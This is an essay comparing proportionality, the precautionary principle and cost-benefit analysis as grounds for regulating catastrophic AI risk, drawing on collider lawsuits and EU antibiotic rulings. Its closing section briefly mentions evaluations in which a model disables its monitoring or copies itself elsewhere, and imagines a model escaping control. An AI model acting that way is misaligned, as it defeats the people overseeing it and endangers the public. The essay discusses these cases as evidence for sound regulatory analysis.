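# Proportionality, precaution and cost-benefit analysis applied to low-probability catastrophic AI risk

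## What proportionality, precaution and cost-benefit analysis each ask

Lawyers and regulators have three main methods for deciding whether to restrict an activity because of a harm that may never happen. European courts apply a proportionality test, in which a judge weighs a restriction against the purpose it serves. Under the precautionary principle, which appears in environmental treaties and in EU law, lack of scientific certainty is not by itself a reason to postpone action against serious harm. American federal agencies use cost-benefit analysis, comparing a rule's costs with its benefits, in money where they can. These methods developed in response to familiar hazards such as chemicals, food and air pollution. The catastrophe that some AI researchers fear, in which a very capable AI system kills people on an enormous scale, has never happened, and nobody knows how likely it is.

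A hypothetical rule makes the methods easier to compare. Suppose a government wants developers of the most advanced AI models to complete a long programme of safety testing before release, at a total cost of $10 billion. It wants the testing because, without it, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that one of these models will cause ten million deaths. Officials believe the testing would halve that chance. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

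A European judge would ask whether the testing could work and whether something less burdensome would work as well, but might never ask how likely the catastrophe is. A mild version of the precautionary principle would allow the government to act, while a severe one would require developers to prove their models safe before releasing them. An American agency would put a dollar value on the deaths avoided. The rule would pass easily on these numbers, but would fail if the chance of catastrophe were one in 100,000.

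### The proportionality test

The treaty basis for the proportionality test is Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union, in the *Title I Common Provisions*, under which EU action, in both substance and form, "shall not exceed what is necessary" for meeting the Treaties' aims. On its own, that wording covers only necessity, and judges added the rest of the test. In *Schräder* (1989), a case about charges on businesses, the European Court of Justice treated proportionality as a general principle of law, according to the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law's *Principle of Proportionality*. In *The Queen/Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte FEDESA and Others* (1990), the Court applied much the same formula to outright bans on an economic activity.

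A judge first asks whether the measure has a legitimate aim, and preventing ten million deaths plainly is one. The judge then asks three questions, which ACA-Europe's *Proportionality*, a glossary entry from an association of Europe's highest administrative courts, labels suitability, necessity and proportionality in the narrow sense. A measure is suitable if it can achieve its aim. If the tests cannot detect the behaviour that would lead to disaster, the rule is unsuitable, however terrible the disaster would be. A measure is necessary if no less restrictive one would achieve the aim, so a developer might argue that inspections after release or limits on a few dangerous uses would be enough. A measure is proportionate in the narrow sense if the benefit of achieving the aim exceeds the harm the measure does.

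Much depends on how strictly the judge examines these questions. In *Pillbox 38* (2016), a case in which scientists disagreed about the danger, the European Court of Justice upheld two EU rules on electronic cigarettes. One required manufacturers to notify the authorities six months before selling a new product, and the other capped the nicotine in the liquid at 20 milligrams per millilitre. Pillbox, the manufacturer that challenged the rules, argued that its products were largely harmless and helped smokers quit, while the EU institutions feared that they would addict people who had never smoked. The Court held that legislators have broad discretion where they must make political, economic and social choices and assess complex evidence, and that judges should intervene only against a "manifestly inappropriate" measure.

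Pillbox had proposed common technical standards for the whole EU as a lighter alternative to notification. The Court rejected this because nobody could write such standards without solid data about the product, and the legislature had none when it acted. A court could, for the same reason, reject an AI developer's request for fixed technical standards in place of case-by-case testing. When too little is known to estimate a risk well, it is also hard to design a milder remedy, which helps the regulator at the step where a company would expect to win.

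One weakness of the analogy is that, for an AI model that kills millions, people dispute whether the hazard exists as well as its size. Pillbox itself conceded that the liquid and vapour contain toxic and carcinogenic components, so the dispute before the Court was about the size of an identified hazard.

### Weak and strong precaution

The standard statement of the weak form of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. Where a threat is serious or irreversible, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental damage. A government that relied on this wording could adopt the testing rule before scientists agreed about the danger. It would still have to consider the $10 billion cost, because the wording covers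 only cost-effective measures, and nothing in the wording would oblige it to adopt the rule.

*The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein 2002) gives two examples of stronger forms of the precautionary principle. Under the 1982 World Charter for Nature, an activity should not go ahead when people do not fully understand its possible harms. The Wingspread Declaration, which a meeting of environmentalists issued in 1998, places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity and applies to any threat to health or the environment, serious or not. Under such a rule, the $10 billion would hardly matter. Developers would have to show that their models could not cause the ten million deaths, and it is hard to see what evidence would be enough.

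Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, does not object to the weak form. *The Paralyzing Principle* argues that the strong form forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries risks. Strict testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good drugs from them. A ban on nuclear power may lead to more use of coal. Expensive regulation can even cause deaths by making people poorer, and Sunstein cites, without endorsing, estimates of one death for every $7 million, $15 million or $50 million of regulatory cost. At one death per $15 million, the imagined testing rule would cause about 670 deaths. It might also delay an AI system that would have helped to cure a disease. A regulator who must avoid every plausible risk of death can therefore neither adopt the rule nor reject it.

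That argument defeats the strong principle as a complete method for making decisions. It weakens the case for precaution against one outstanding danger much less, since 670 deaths are far fewer than the 5,000 that the testing would prevent on average. But this reply depends on comparing magnitudes, which is not part of the strong principle. Sunstein accepts a revised principle under which regulators would give low-probability catastrophes careful attention and weigh them against the other risks involved.

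European law uses precaution and proportionality together. In the electronic cigarette case, the European Court of Justice described precaution as permission to restrict a product when studies are inconclusive but real harm to public health remains likely "should the risk materialise". The Court then used that permission within the proportionality test, as a reason for finding the notification duty appropriate. Precaution therefore helps to show that there is a risk to act against, while proportionality limits what the legislature may do about it.

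### Cost-benefit analysis and the price of a life

American agencies work under Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993. It replaced a 1981 order by President Reagan that told agencies to regulate only if the benefits outweighed the costs. As the Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* notes, Clinton's order refers to benefits that "justify" the costs, and every later administration has kept it. The softer wording allows agencies to consider benefits they cannot price.

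The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, enforces the order. According to the Center for Effective Government, a group that monitored federal regulation, an agency must send OIRA the text of any significant rule, a statement of why the country needs it and an assessment of its costs and benefits. For an economically significant rule, the agency must also quantify the costs and benefits as far as possible and explain why it prefers the rule to reasonable alternatives. OIRA then has 90 days to review the rule, with one possible 30-day extension. OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) gives the main threshold for economic significance as an annual effect of $100 million, which a $10 billion testing programme would almost certainly cross. The White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215*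 (2025) extended the system to agencies historically independent of the president. The order does not bind Congress, so if Congress wrote the testing requirement directly into a statute, nobody would have to show that its benefits justified its costs.

To compare deaths with dollars, agencies use the value of a statistical life. Suppose that each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to escape a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. Economists estimate such sums from real behaviour, such as the extra wages that workers demand for dangerous jobs, and American agencies use a figure of about $10 million. This figure is a price for small reductions in risk across many people, not the worth of a particular person.

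Cost-benefit analysis compares the imagined rule's expected benefit with its cost. A one-in-a-thousand chance of ten million deaths equals 10,000 deaths on average. If testing halves that chance, it prevents 5,000 deaths on average. Valued at $10 million each, they amount to a benefit of $50 billion, five times the cost. If the chance is instead one in 100,000, testing prevents 50 deaths on average, and the benefit is $500 million, a twentieth of the cost. The result therefore depends on a probability that the agency has no established way of measuring. The calculation also treats ten million deaths in one event as exactly ten million times as bad as one death, which leaves out any additional harm from the collapse of a society.

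### Expected value and missing probabilities

The 10,000 deaths in that calculation are an expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. AI safety researchers reason this way because the losses they consider, up to human extinction and the loss of every later generation, are so large that even a small probability of them makes the expected loss enormous. Researchers disagree about whether the probability is small, with some putting it at one in ten or higher and others close to zero.

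Calculating an expected value requires a probability, and there may not be one to use. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can attach probabilities to the outcomes, from uncertainty, where they can list the outcomes but not their probabilities. An insurer who prices car accidents faces risk. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022) quotes John Maynard Keynes's 1937 examples of uncertainty, which include the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King put "our subjection to robots" in the same class and think that probabilities for such things mislead. A regulator facing Knightian uncertainty cannot complete an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, so some theorists turn to precaution, or to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

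Phillips-Robins rejects that move, using an argument from Milton Friedman. People who say they cannot put a probability on a terrorist attack in the subway still take the subway, so they behave as if they thought the probability was tiny. A related argument is that a bookmaker can devise a set of bets that is certain to take money from anyone whose odds break the rules of probability. Critics reply that a sensible person can refuse to bet on outlandish events. Phillips-Robins answers that a regulator cannot refuse to decide, because leaving AI developers alone is also a decision.

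This is right about regulators, but it proves less than it seems to. If a life is valued at $10 million, the imagined testing rule breaks even if it lowers the chance of disaster by one in 10,000. A regulator who adopts the rule acts as if the reduction is at least that large, and one who rejects it acts as if the reduction is smaller. Neither choice is evidence of how large the reduction is, and Keynes thought such evidence was missing. Phillips-Robins concedes part of the point by recommending that agencies include a full qualitative justification with any calculation that multiplies a very low probability by a very large loss.

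### Europe and America compared

A simple view is that Europe regulates early because it follows the precautionary principle, while America waits for proof because it relies on cost-benefit analysis. The political scientist David Vogel gave a version of this view in *The Politics of Precaution* (2012). He argued that American rules on health, safety and the environment were stricter than Europe's from 1960 to 1990, after which Europe took the lead.

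The best test of the idea comes from a team around Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, whose results appeared in the book *The Reality of Precaution* (2011). *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues, 2005) set out the method. The team gathered nearly 12,000 mentions of risks from published lists, merged duplicates into 2,878 distinct risks and drew 100 of them at random, whereas previous scholars had mostly picked famous disputes, such as the one over genetically modified food. For every year from 1970 to 2004, two researchers independently scored each risk +1 if European regulation was stricter, −1 if American regulation was stricter, and 0 if the two were equal or the researchers could not tell. They then settled their differences by discussion.

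The average over the whole period was close to zero, with no statistically significant difference between the two sides. The individual risks followed very mixed paths:

| Pattern, 1970–2004 | Risks out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Shift towards Europe | 21 |
| Shift towards the United States | 14 |
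| Oscillating or otherwise complex | 12 |

Relative precaution shifted slightly towards Europe after about 1990, but by 2004 the European lead was still less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to +1. Some features of the method favour a finding of parity. Hammitt and colleagues scored a tie by default and found no information for 12 of the risks. They compared governments' announced rules, not how firmly officials enforced them, and gave trivial and grave risks the same weight.

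Vogel focused on the weighting and suggested that Europe would prove more precautionary on the risks that matter most. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013), in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, replied that the United States had been more precautionary since 1990 about tobacco and fine particles in the air, arguably the deadliest hazards in either book. The United States had also been more precautionary about terrorism and mad cow disease, while Europe was stricter on genetically modified food, toxic chemicals and climate change. Their reply is persuasive against a general European lead, but it doesn't establish how either side treats any particular new technology, and the scores stop in 2004, long before governments began to regulate advanced AI. Fabry and Garbasso (2014), in *The Reality of Precaution*, a summary of the book for a European think tank, concluded that claims of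 a more precautionary Europe rest largely on stereotypes.

The EU also uses these analytical methods. Wiener and colleagues point out that it has carried out impact assessments of its own proposals since 2001 and has strengthened them over time. Rose-Ackerman (2013), in *Precaution, Proportionality, and Cost/Benefit Analysis*, quotes a European Commission paper of 2000 that calls for an economic cost-benefit analysis of precautionary measures where appropriate and possible, though with greater weight for public health than for economic considerations. Impact assessments inform European legislators but do not bind them. The European Court of Justice held that the electronic cigarette rules Pillbox challenged were not disproportionate merely because they had never undergone such an assessment.

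Congress has sometimes told agencies to ignore costs. The Clean Air Act calls for air-quality standards with an "adequate margin of safety", which Sunstein counts as a precautionary approach. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency may not consider cost when it sets those standards. For toxic substances in the workplace, the Court had ruled in 1981 that Congress wanted the most protective standard industry could feasibly meet, without a balancing of costs and benefits. If Congress modeled an AI statute on the Clean Air Act, an American agency could impose the imagined testing rule without having to show that the rule was worth $10 billion.

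## The Large Hadron Collider: a remote chance of destroying the Earth

Courts in Germany and the United States have ruled on claims that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) might destroy the Earth. The LHC is a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva in which physicists accelerate particles almost to the speed of light and smash them together. CERN, an intergovernmental laboratory for particle physics, started it in 2008. The feared harm was as great as any that people fear from AI, and most physicists thought its probability was zero or nearly zero.

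### Black holes, strangelets and cosmic rays

One fear was that the LHC would create a microscopic black hole. This is impossible under Einstein's theory of gravity, because gravity between fundamental particles is far too weak. But some physicists speculate that space has extra dimensions, which might make gravity strong enough at the LHC's energies. A black hole that formed this way and survived could draw in the matter around it and grow until it consumed the Earth.

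The other fear concerned strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing a type of quark that ordinary atoms lack. A stable, negatively charged strangelet would attract a nearby atomic nucleus, fuse with it and become a larger strangelet. According to *The Big One* (Parson, 2007), this chain reaction could reduce the Earth to a sphere about 100 metres across.

Johnson (2017) recounts in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* how the case for the LHC's safety changed several times. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might. CERN then relied on Hawking radiation, a process that should make small black holes evaporate at once. But nobody had observed this process, and in 2004 a pioneer of the theory questioned it. CERN commissioned new work that did not depend on Hawking radiation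 alone.

The main argument that the LHC was safe relied on cosmic rays, particles from space that strike the Earth, some with far more energy than the LHC can produce. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated in CERN's official assessment, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, that more than 3×10²² cosmic rays of at least equivalent energy have hit the Earth since it formed. The Earth has therefore survived the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC research programmes. Across the visible universe, cosmic-ray collisions have amounted to about 10³¹ such programmes.

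The comparison with cosmic rays is imperfect because a cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so whatever it creates moves fast and might pass straight through the Earth. The LHC's beams meet head-on, and their products could be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues replied that a black hole with an electric charge would stop inside the Earth or the Sun even if a cosmic ray created it. A neutral one would stop inside a white dwarf or a neutron star, which are much denser, and astronomers can see that such stars survive for very long periods.

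### The German ruling

In the German case, a citizen living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, relied on her constitutional right to life. She wanted the German government, a member of CERN, to press for a cap on the LHC's energy at the level of older accelerators until experiments had disproved the warnings. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to hear her complaint (BVerfG 2010, 2 BvR 2502/08).

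Much of the court's reasoning favours precaution. The greater the potential harm to life, the lower the probability at which the state must act. If a scientific project might cause harm on an apocalyptic scale, that harm must be ruled out for practical purposes, judged by current science and technology. If experts cannot fully exclude an intelligible way for the catastrophe to happen, the state must take suitable precautions and stop contributing to the risk.

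The complainant lost because she first had to show that a danger existed, and she did not. The court required her to address the evidence against her theory, argue at an adequate technical level and describe a causal route that others could test independently. It was not enough to express general distrust of the laws of physics or to demand that the government disprove the warning. Some of her supporting ideas, including an "atto-quasar", were by her own account unpublished and not worked out even in outline.

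The size of the possible harm did not relieve her of this burden. In the court's view, the state must act on the size of a harm only once someone has given a substantiated warning. Otherwise anyone could stop any experiment by describing a terrible enough result, and officials could not tell relevant warnings from mere prophecy. The judges contrasted the LHC with nuclear power, where everyone agreed that deadly radioactivity existed and the dispute was about controlling it. EU courts similarly do not allow precaution against a purely hypothetical risk.

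The probability needed to justify action therefore falls as the harm grows, but the argument must always meet the same minimum standard. That standard is a sensible defence against invented disasters, but it favours whoever employs the experts. Johnson points out that about half the world's particle physicists do research at CERN and that most of the others know them. Four of the five physicists who wrote CERN's 2008 review worked in its theory division, and one of them, John Ellis, later called the outcome of such reviews "a foregone conclusion". These ties don't make their physics wrong, but an outsider challenging it in court needed expertise that few people without ties to CERN had, and the court left scientific disputes to the government.

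### The American suit

Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in Hawaii in March 2008, before the LHC started. They argued that American agencies should have prepared an environmental impact statement before helping to build the collider. The National Environmental Policy Act requires such a statement for "major Federal actions" that significantly affect the environment.

In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case because American involvement in the collider was too slight to count as a major federal action. U.S. agencies had paid $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, and the United States was only a non-voting observer on CERN's council. Sancho and Wagner had also invoked the European precautionary principle, which Gillmor rejected because it was not part of American law. She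 accepted that scientists disagreed about the danger, but wrote that Congress had not passed the environmental statute to have such disagreements argued in federal court.

Wagner appealed and lost on a different ground. In the Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), three judges held that he lacked standing, the right to bring the case. Standing requires a credible threat of harm, and a "speculative fear of future harm" does not qualify. Even a credible threat would not have been enough, because CERN had built and controlled the collider and the missing American paperwork did not cause the alleged danger. Wagner had never properly served CERN with the lawsuit, so no ruling in his favour could have stopped the collider. The decision is unpublished and sets no precedent.

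The requirement to show a credible threat was the only one that concerned the danger itself, and the judges dealt with it in a few sentences. A plaintiff suing an American AI company would avoid the problem of an absent foreign defendant but would still have to show that the threat was credible.

### How small a probability is small enough?

None of these courts put a number on an acceptable risk. The physicist Adrian Kent had already tried to do so for an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which began operating at Brookhaven National Laboratory in 2000. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Brookhaven's advisers concluded that theory alone excluded a strangelet disaster, and added that the Moon had survived billions of years of cosmic rays. A team at CERN used astronomical evidence to calculate that the chance of disaster over RHIC's ten-year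 life was below one in 50 million, which it called "a safe and stringent upper bound".

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) multiplied that bound by the world's population of six billion and got 120 expected deaths. The same calculation with Brookhaven's most cautious bound, about one in 100,000, gave 60,000. Kent argued that no government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, so a bound of that size could not by itself show that the experiment was safe. Alvaro de Rujula, who led the CERN panel, called the multiplication "absurd".

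The figure of 120 deaths comes from an upper bound, the largest risk consistent with the evidence, and is not a forecast. Kent accepted that the true risk was zero if current theory was right. He objected to the claim that the astronomical evidence was reassuring enough without the theory, and Brookhaven's advisers then withdrew that claim.

Kent derived a much stricter limit from British rules on nuclear waste, which allowed at most a one-in-a-million annual chance of an accident that might kill about five people. Killing everyone would be roughly a billion times worse, so by the same standard its probability should be roughly a billion times lower, or 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Counting future generations lowers the limit further. If ten billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, each for a century, extinction would prevent 10¹⁷ lives, and the limit would fall to 10⁻²²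 a year.

Kent conceded that these limits leave out the benefits of research, which might include discoveries that save many lives. Some officials at Brookhaven and CERN had discussed a looser standard, under which an experiment is acceptable if its risk of ending humanity is lower than the risk from asteroids, which is about one in a billion a year. Kent replied that the existence of a natural risk does not justify adding an avoidable one.

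Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, applied cost-benefit analysis to RHIC and three other dangers in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). The Harvard Crimson reported a calculation based on the book, in which a one-in-ten-million chance of disaster over a decade amounts to 60 expected deaths a year. Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, which gives the same chance of disaster an expected cost of $60 million over the decade. Mises Daily, a libertarian outlet, ridiculed the $600 trillion figure as an unintended refutation of the whole method.

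The $600 trillion equals $100,000 for each person then alive, a hundredth of the value American agencies use for a statistical life. At $10 million per life, the expected cost would be $6 billion. Posner's valuations are also inconsistent. In a talk reported by Reason, he put the cost of a bioterrorist attack that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, more than his figure for human extinction. Parson concluded that Posner had developed the framework thinly and applied it unevenly. The $600 trillion is still usable as a lower bound, since any precaution it justifies would also be justified by a higher figure.

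### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Gary Feldman, a Harvard science professor, told The Harvard Crimson that weighing risks against benefits is useful only if the risk is not zero. But a physicist who calculates that a risk is zero may have made a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, built their argument on that possibility. Let X be the catastrophe and A the proposition that the safety argument is sound. Then:

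P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its reasoning is sound. Suppose this chance is one in a billion, one in a thousand such reports has a serious flaw, and the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand if this report has one. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the probability of catastrophe, a thousand times the report's own figure.

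Serious flaws in research papers are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The CERN team's argument about RHIC had about 30 steps, so an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3 per cent chance of a mistake somewhere. RHIC had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the reasoning: the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because people can live only on a planet that has survived. After correcting for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

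For the LHC, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and that only one safety argument in 10,000 was flawed. The chance of disaster if the argument was flawed would then have to be below 0.15 per cent, which they thought too bold to assume without further argument. They wanted more analysis before anyone relied on CERN's review, although they praised its use of several arguments, each of which would still hold if the previous one failed.

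The weakest number in "Probing the Improbable" is the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, and the paper acknowledges that it has very little basis for this estimate. Even if a safety review contained an error, the collider would still have to produce a black hole, and several well-supported parts of physics would have to be wrong for that black hole to be stable. The RHIC correction, for example, fixed a real flaw, but the danger was still remote. The paper's argument is a convincing reason not to take one in a billion literally, but a much weaker reason to keep the LHC switched off. By the same argument, showing that a risk is below Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵ is almost impossible, because the chance of an error in any proof would be far larger.

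The BVerfG instead treated the possibility that accepted science is mistaken as a residual risk that everyone in a technological society must bear. It reasoned that large experiments would otherwise be impossible. Ord and colleagues considered a similar objection, that their method would forbid even dropping a pencil. They replied that there is no known mechanism by which dropping a pencil could end the world, so dropping it is no more suspect than holding on to it.

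### From colliders to AI

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price (2023) applies much the same reasoning to AI, in response to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Because wrongly dismissing an extinction risk is far worse than wrongly investigating one, he places the burden of proof on those who dismiss it, and says they must allow for the chance that they are mistaken. Price suggests the record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. In a world of eight billion people, a one-in-ten-million chance of extinction still means 800 expected deaths, which Kent would have rejected.

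One objection is that nobody has reliable probabilities for AI. Price answers that decision-makers often have to use rough expert judgement, as they did with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers said they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Another objection is that people could then justify forbidding anything by imagining a large enough disaster, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Many estimates are, but sceptics dispute them, and Price's principle is more useful for deciding whether a risk deserves investigation than for deciding what restriction it would justify.

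The analogy between colliders and AI is weakest on the evidence. Physicists had a well-tested theory of matter, and cosmic rays had produced similar collisions for billions of years. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how a system more capable than people would behave, and no natural precedent to study. Nobody can therefore calculate even a disputed upper bound on the risk, like the one Kent criticised. Under the German ruling, a government would struggle to show that science had practically excluded an AI catastrophe. A complainant would also struggle to give a testable account of how AI would cause one, though published warnings from leading AI scientists would be a better start than an unpublished theory about an atto-quasar.

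Correcting for flawed reasoning can multiply an estimate of one in a billion by a thousand, but it barely changes an estimate of one in ten. In the AI debate, the correction therefore matters mainly for people who are confident that the risk is negligible. Ord and colleagues also recommend testing a risk estimate against smaller, more frequent accidents of the same kind. Strangelets have never caused any, but AI systems already fail in minor ways, and those failures could improve the estimates if they turn out to predict larger failures.

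## Antibiotics in animal feed: how EU courts test precaution

EU judges set out their fullest test for precaution in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), a case about antibiotics in pig and chicken feed. For decades farmers had mixed small doses into the feed to make the animals grow faster. In December 1998 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, banned four of these antibiotics. Pfizer Animal Health, the world's only producer of one of them, virginiamycin, sued. The Court of First Instance, then the EU's lower court, upheld the ban even though nobody had proved that the practice harmed people.

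### The ban on virginiamycin

Bacteria in animals that eat virginiamycin can become resistant to it and to related antibiotics, the streptogramins. If the resistance passed to bacteria in people through meat, animal droppings or contaminated water, doctors could lose the streptogramins as a treatment for dangerous infections, including some that few drugs still worked against. A House of Lords committee reported that a new streptogramin, Synercid, was British public health laboratories' best hope against enterococci resistant to several other antibiotics.

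Denmark banned virginiamycin before the EU did. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, recounts that the Danish laboratory whose report was behind the ban admitted there was no acute threat, since Danish doctors did not yet use streptogramins. In July 1998 the EU's Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition concluded that the Danish data did not justify a ban. It held that nobody could fully assess the risk without measuring how much resistance passes from livestock to people. Days later Denmark submitted new evidence of such a transfer from an experiment on live rats, and the committee replied only that it added no new information.

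Other experts were more worried. A 1997 World Health Organization meeting had found enough evidence for concern, and the Dutch Health Council wanted to phase out antibiotic growth promoters even though it did not know how much they contributed to resistance in people. Pfizer's experts answered that streptogramins still worked very well in France and the United States after many years of virginiamycin use in feed. Pfizer argued that a link between this use and resistance in people was very unlikely, but did not claim to have disproved it.

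### From scientific evidence to a political choice

The judges required a scientific risk assessment before any precautionary measure. Experts must make it as thorough as the circumstances allow, and their advice must meet standards of excellence, independence and transparency. If the data are too poor for a full assessment, the authorities may still act.

EU institutions may not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk, which the judges described as mere conjecture that nobody has verified scientifically. The available data must adequately support the claim that there is a risk, even if they do not prove that it exists or how serious it is. The judges also rejected a zero-risk standard, because nobody can prove that an additive will never do harm.

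Deciding how much risk is too much is a political choice. The authorities may consider how severe the harm would be, whether it could be reversed and whether it might appear late. Scientists advise but have no democratic mandate, so the Council could depart from its committee's opinion if it gave reasons of at least the same scientific level. The judges did not treat the committee's dismissal of the rat experiment as a scientific opinion, because it gave no reasons. They also rejected an unpublished substitute analysis from a standing committee that was not an independent scientific body.

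The Council won despite these seemingly strict requirements. The judges found that the EU institutions already knew enough to interpret the rat experiment themselves. In a companion case brought by Alpharma, the maker of another banned antibiotic, the Council had never asked the scientific committee about the product, but the judges accepted evidence about similar antibiotics instead. They also declined to decide whether Pfizer's or the Council's experts were right. Evidence against a link showed that scientists disagreed, which did not make the Council's decision a manifest error.

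### Weighing the ban against its costs

Pfizer argued that the ban did not address the main cause of resistance, which was doctors' overuse of antibiotics. The judges replied that a measure can be suitable without solving the whole problem. Pfizer also wanted the Council to wait for research already under way. But resistance was spreading faster, new antibiotics were reaching the market more slowly, and resistance is almost irreversible once it appears. The Council could therefore put health first even if the ban disrupted the research.

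The United States and Australia had chosen to study the problem before acting. The judges thought their choice proved nothing, since societies may accept different levels of risk. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2000) announced plans to model mathematically how resistance moves from animals to people. Its draft assessment, Claycamp and Hooberman's *Risk Assessment of Streptogramin Resistance in Enterococcus faecium* (2004), appeared almost six years after the European ban.

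The judges called cost-benefit analysis a specific expression of proportionality in cases about managing risk, but they set a low standard for it. They let the Council rely on reports by national bodies, including evidence from Sweden, which had banned antibiotic growth promoters in 1986. Swedish animals suffered more disease for about three years. Farmers then improved hygiene, total antibiotic use on farms fell, and productivity recovered everywhere except in pig farming, where it stayed 2 per cent lower. Two Spanish farming associations estimated that the EU ban would cost Spain's pig and cattle producers about €30 million. The judges did not ask anyone to put a money value on the illness the ban might prevent, and held that public health must weigh more than economic considerations.

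Several facts made that conclusion easy to reach. Farmers could raise animals without virginiamycin, four other antibiotics remained legal, and the Commission had to review the ban by the end of 2000. The Council was therefore weighing a fairly cheap, provisional measure against a nearly permanent harm. Mandatory testing of AI models might fit that description, but a long halt to advanced AI development would not, because it could cost far more and would have no ready substitute.

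### The Commission's conditions and later rulings

While Pfizer's case was pending, the European Commission published guidance on when it would use precaution, the *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). It requires officials to identify a potentially harmful effect and evaluate the science as completely as they can. If the risk remains uncertain, they may act without a numerical probability. They should also consider the views of a scientific minority if it is credible and reputable. The ruling largely reaffirmed this guidance, according to the court's press release, published in Times Higher Education as *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002).

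Any measure must then meet six conditions:

- It is proportional to the level of protection that the authorities have chosen.
- It treats comparable situations alike.
- It is consistent with measures in similar areas.
- It follows an examination of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting.
- It remains open to review as the science develops.
- It can assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence.

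Makers of medicines, pesticides and food additives must prove their products are safe before selling them. EUR-Lex's official summary *The precautionary principle* adds that authorities may place the same burden on other producers case by case, but not as a general rule.

In *Gowan* (2010), a case about limits on the fungicide fenarimol, the European Court of Justice required a comprehensive assessment using the most reliable data. But for cases where studies are inconclusive, it used the "should the risk materialise" wording that it later repeated in a ruling on electronic cigarettes. That wording helps a regulator who faces a catastrophe of unknown probability, because it concerns the harm that would follow if the danger proved real.

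In *Bayer CropScience* (2018), the General Court, as the lower court is now called, upheld restrictions on three insecticides that threatened bees. On the same day it annulled most of the restrictions on another insecticide, fipronil, because the Commission had not assessed the consequences of acting and of not acting. The court treated costs and benefits more strictly than it had in *Pfizer*. The fipronil restrictions were a Commission decision, whereas the electronic cigarette rules, which survived without an impact assessment, were legislation.

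Precaution can also limit a decision to allow a product. Leonelli, in *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise*, treats it as an inner limit on the EU institutions' discretion. In 2007, EU judges annulled the approval of the weedkiller paraquat after Sweden challenged it. *Blaise* (2019) arose when French activists damaged containers of the weedkiller glyphosate and argued in their defence that the EU's pesticide law was not precautionary enough. The European Court of Justice upheld the law, a ruling on which *Fact or Fiction* comments. The Court held that companies may supply their own safety studies, but that officials must also consider other reliable research and must not always give the companies' studies the greatest weight.

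### What evidence would be enough for AI?

Suppose the EU restricted advanced AI models because one might escape human control and kill millions of people, and a developer challenged the restriction, arguing that the danger was purely hypothetical. Nobody had shown that virginiamycin harmed patients either, but scientists had evidence for several of the steps that could lead to that harm. The EU would need similar evidence for the steps between a misbehaving model and mass death.

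Evaluations, which are controlled tests of what a model can and will do, are the closest equivalent of the rat experiment. A test in which a model disables its monitoring or copies itself to another computer supports one step in the case for catastrophic risk, but it does not show that the model could defeat every other safeguard or kill anyone. Incidents outside the laboratory would strengthen the case if they involved the same mechanism, while a chatbot's factual mistakes would add very little. The EU could make its case more easily for a narrower danger, such as a model that helps someone create a pandemic virus, because pandemics are known to kill millions.

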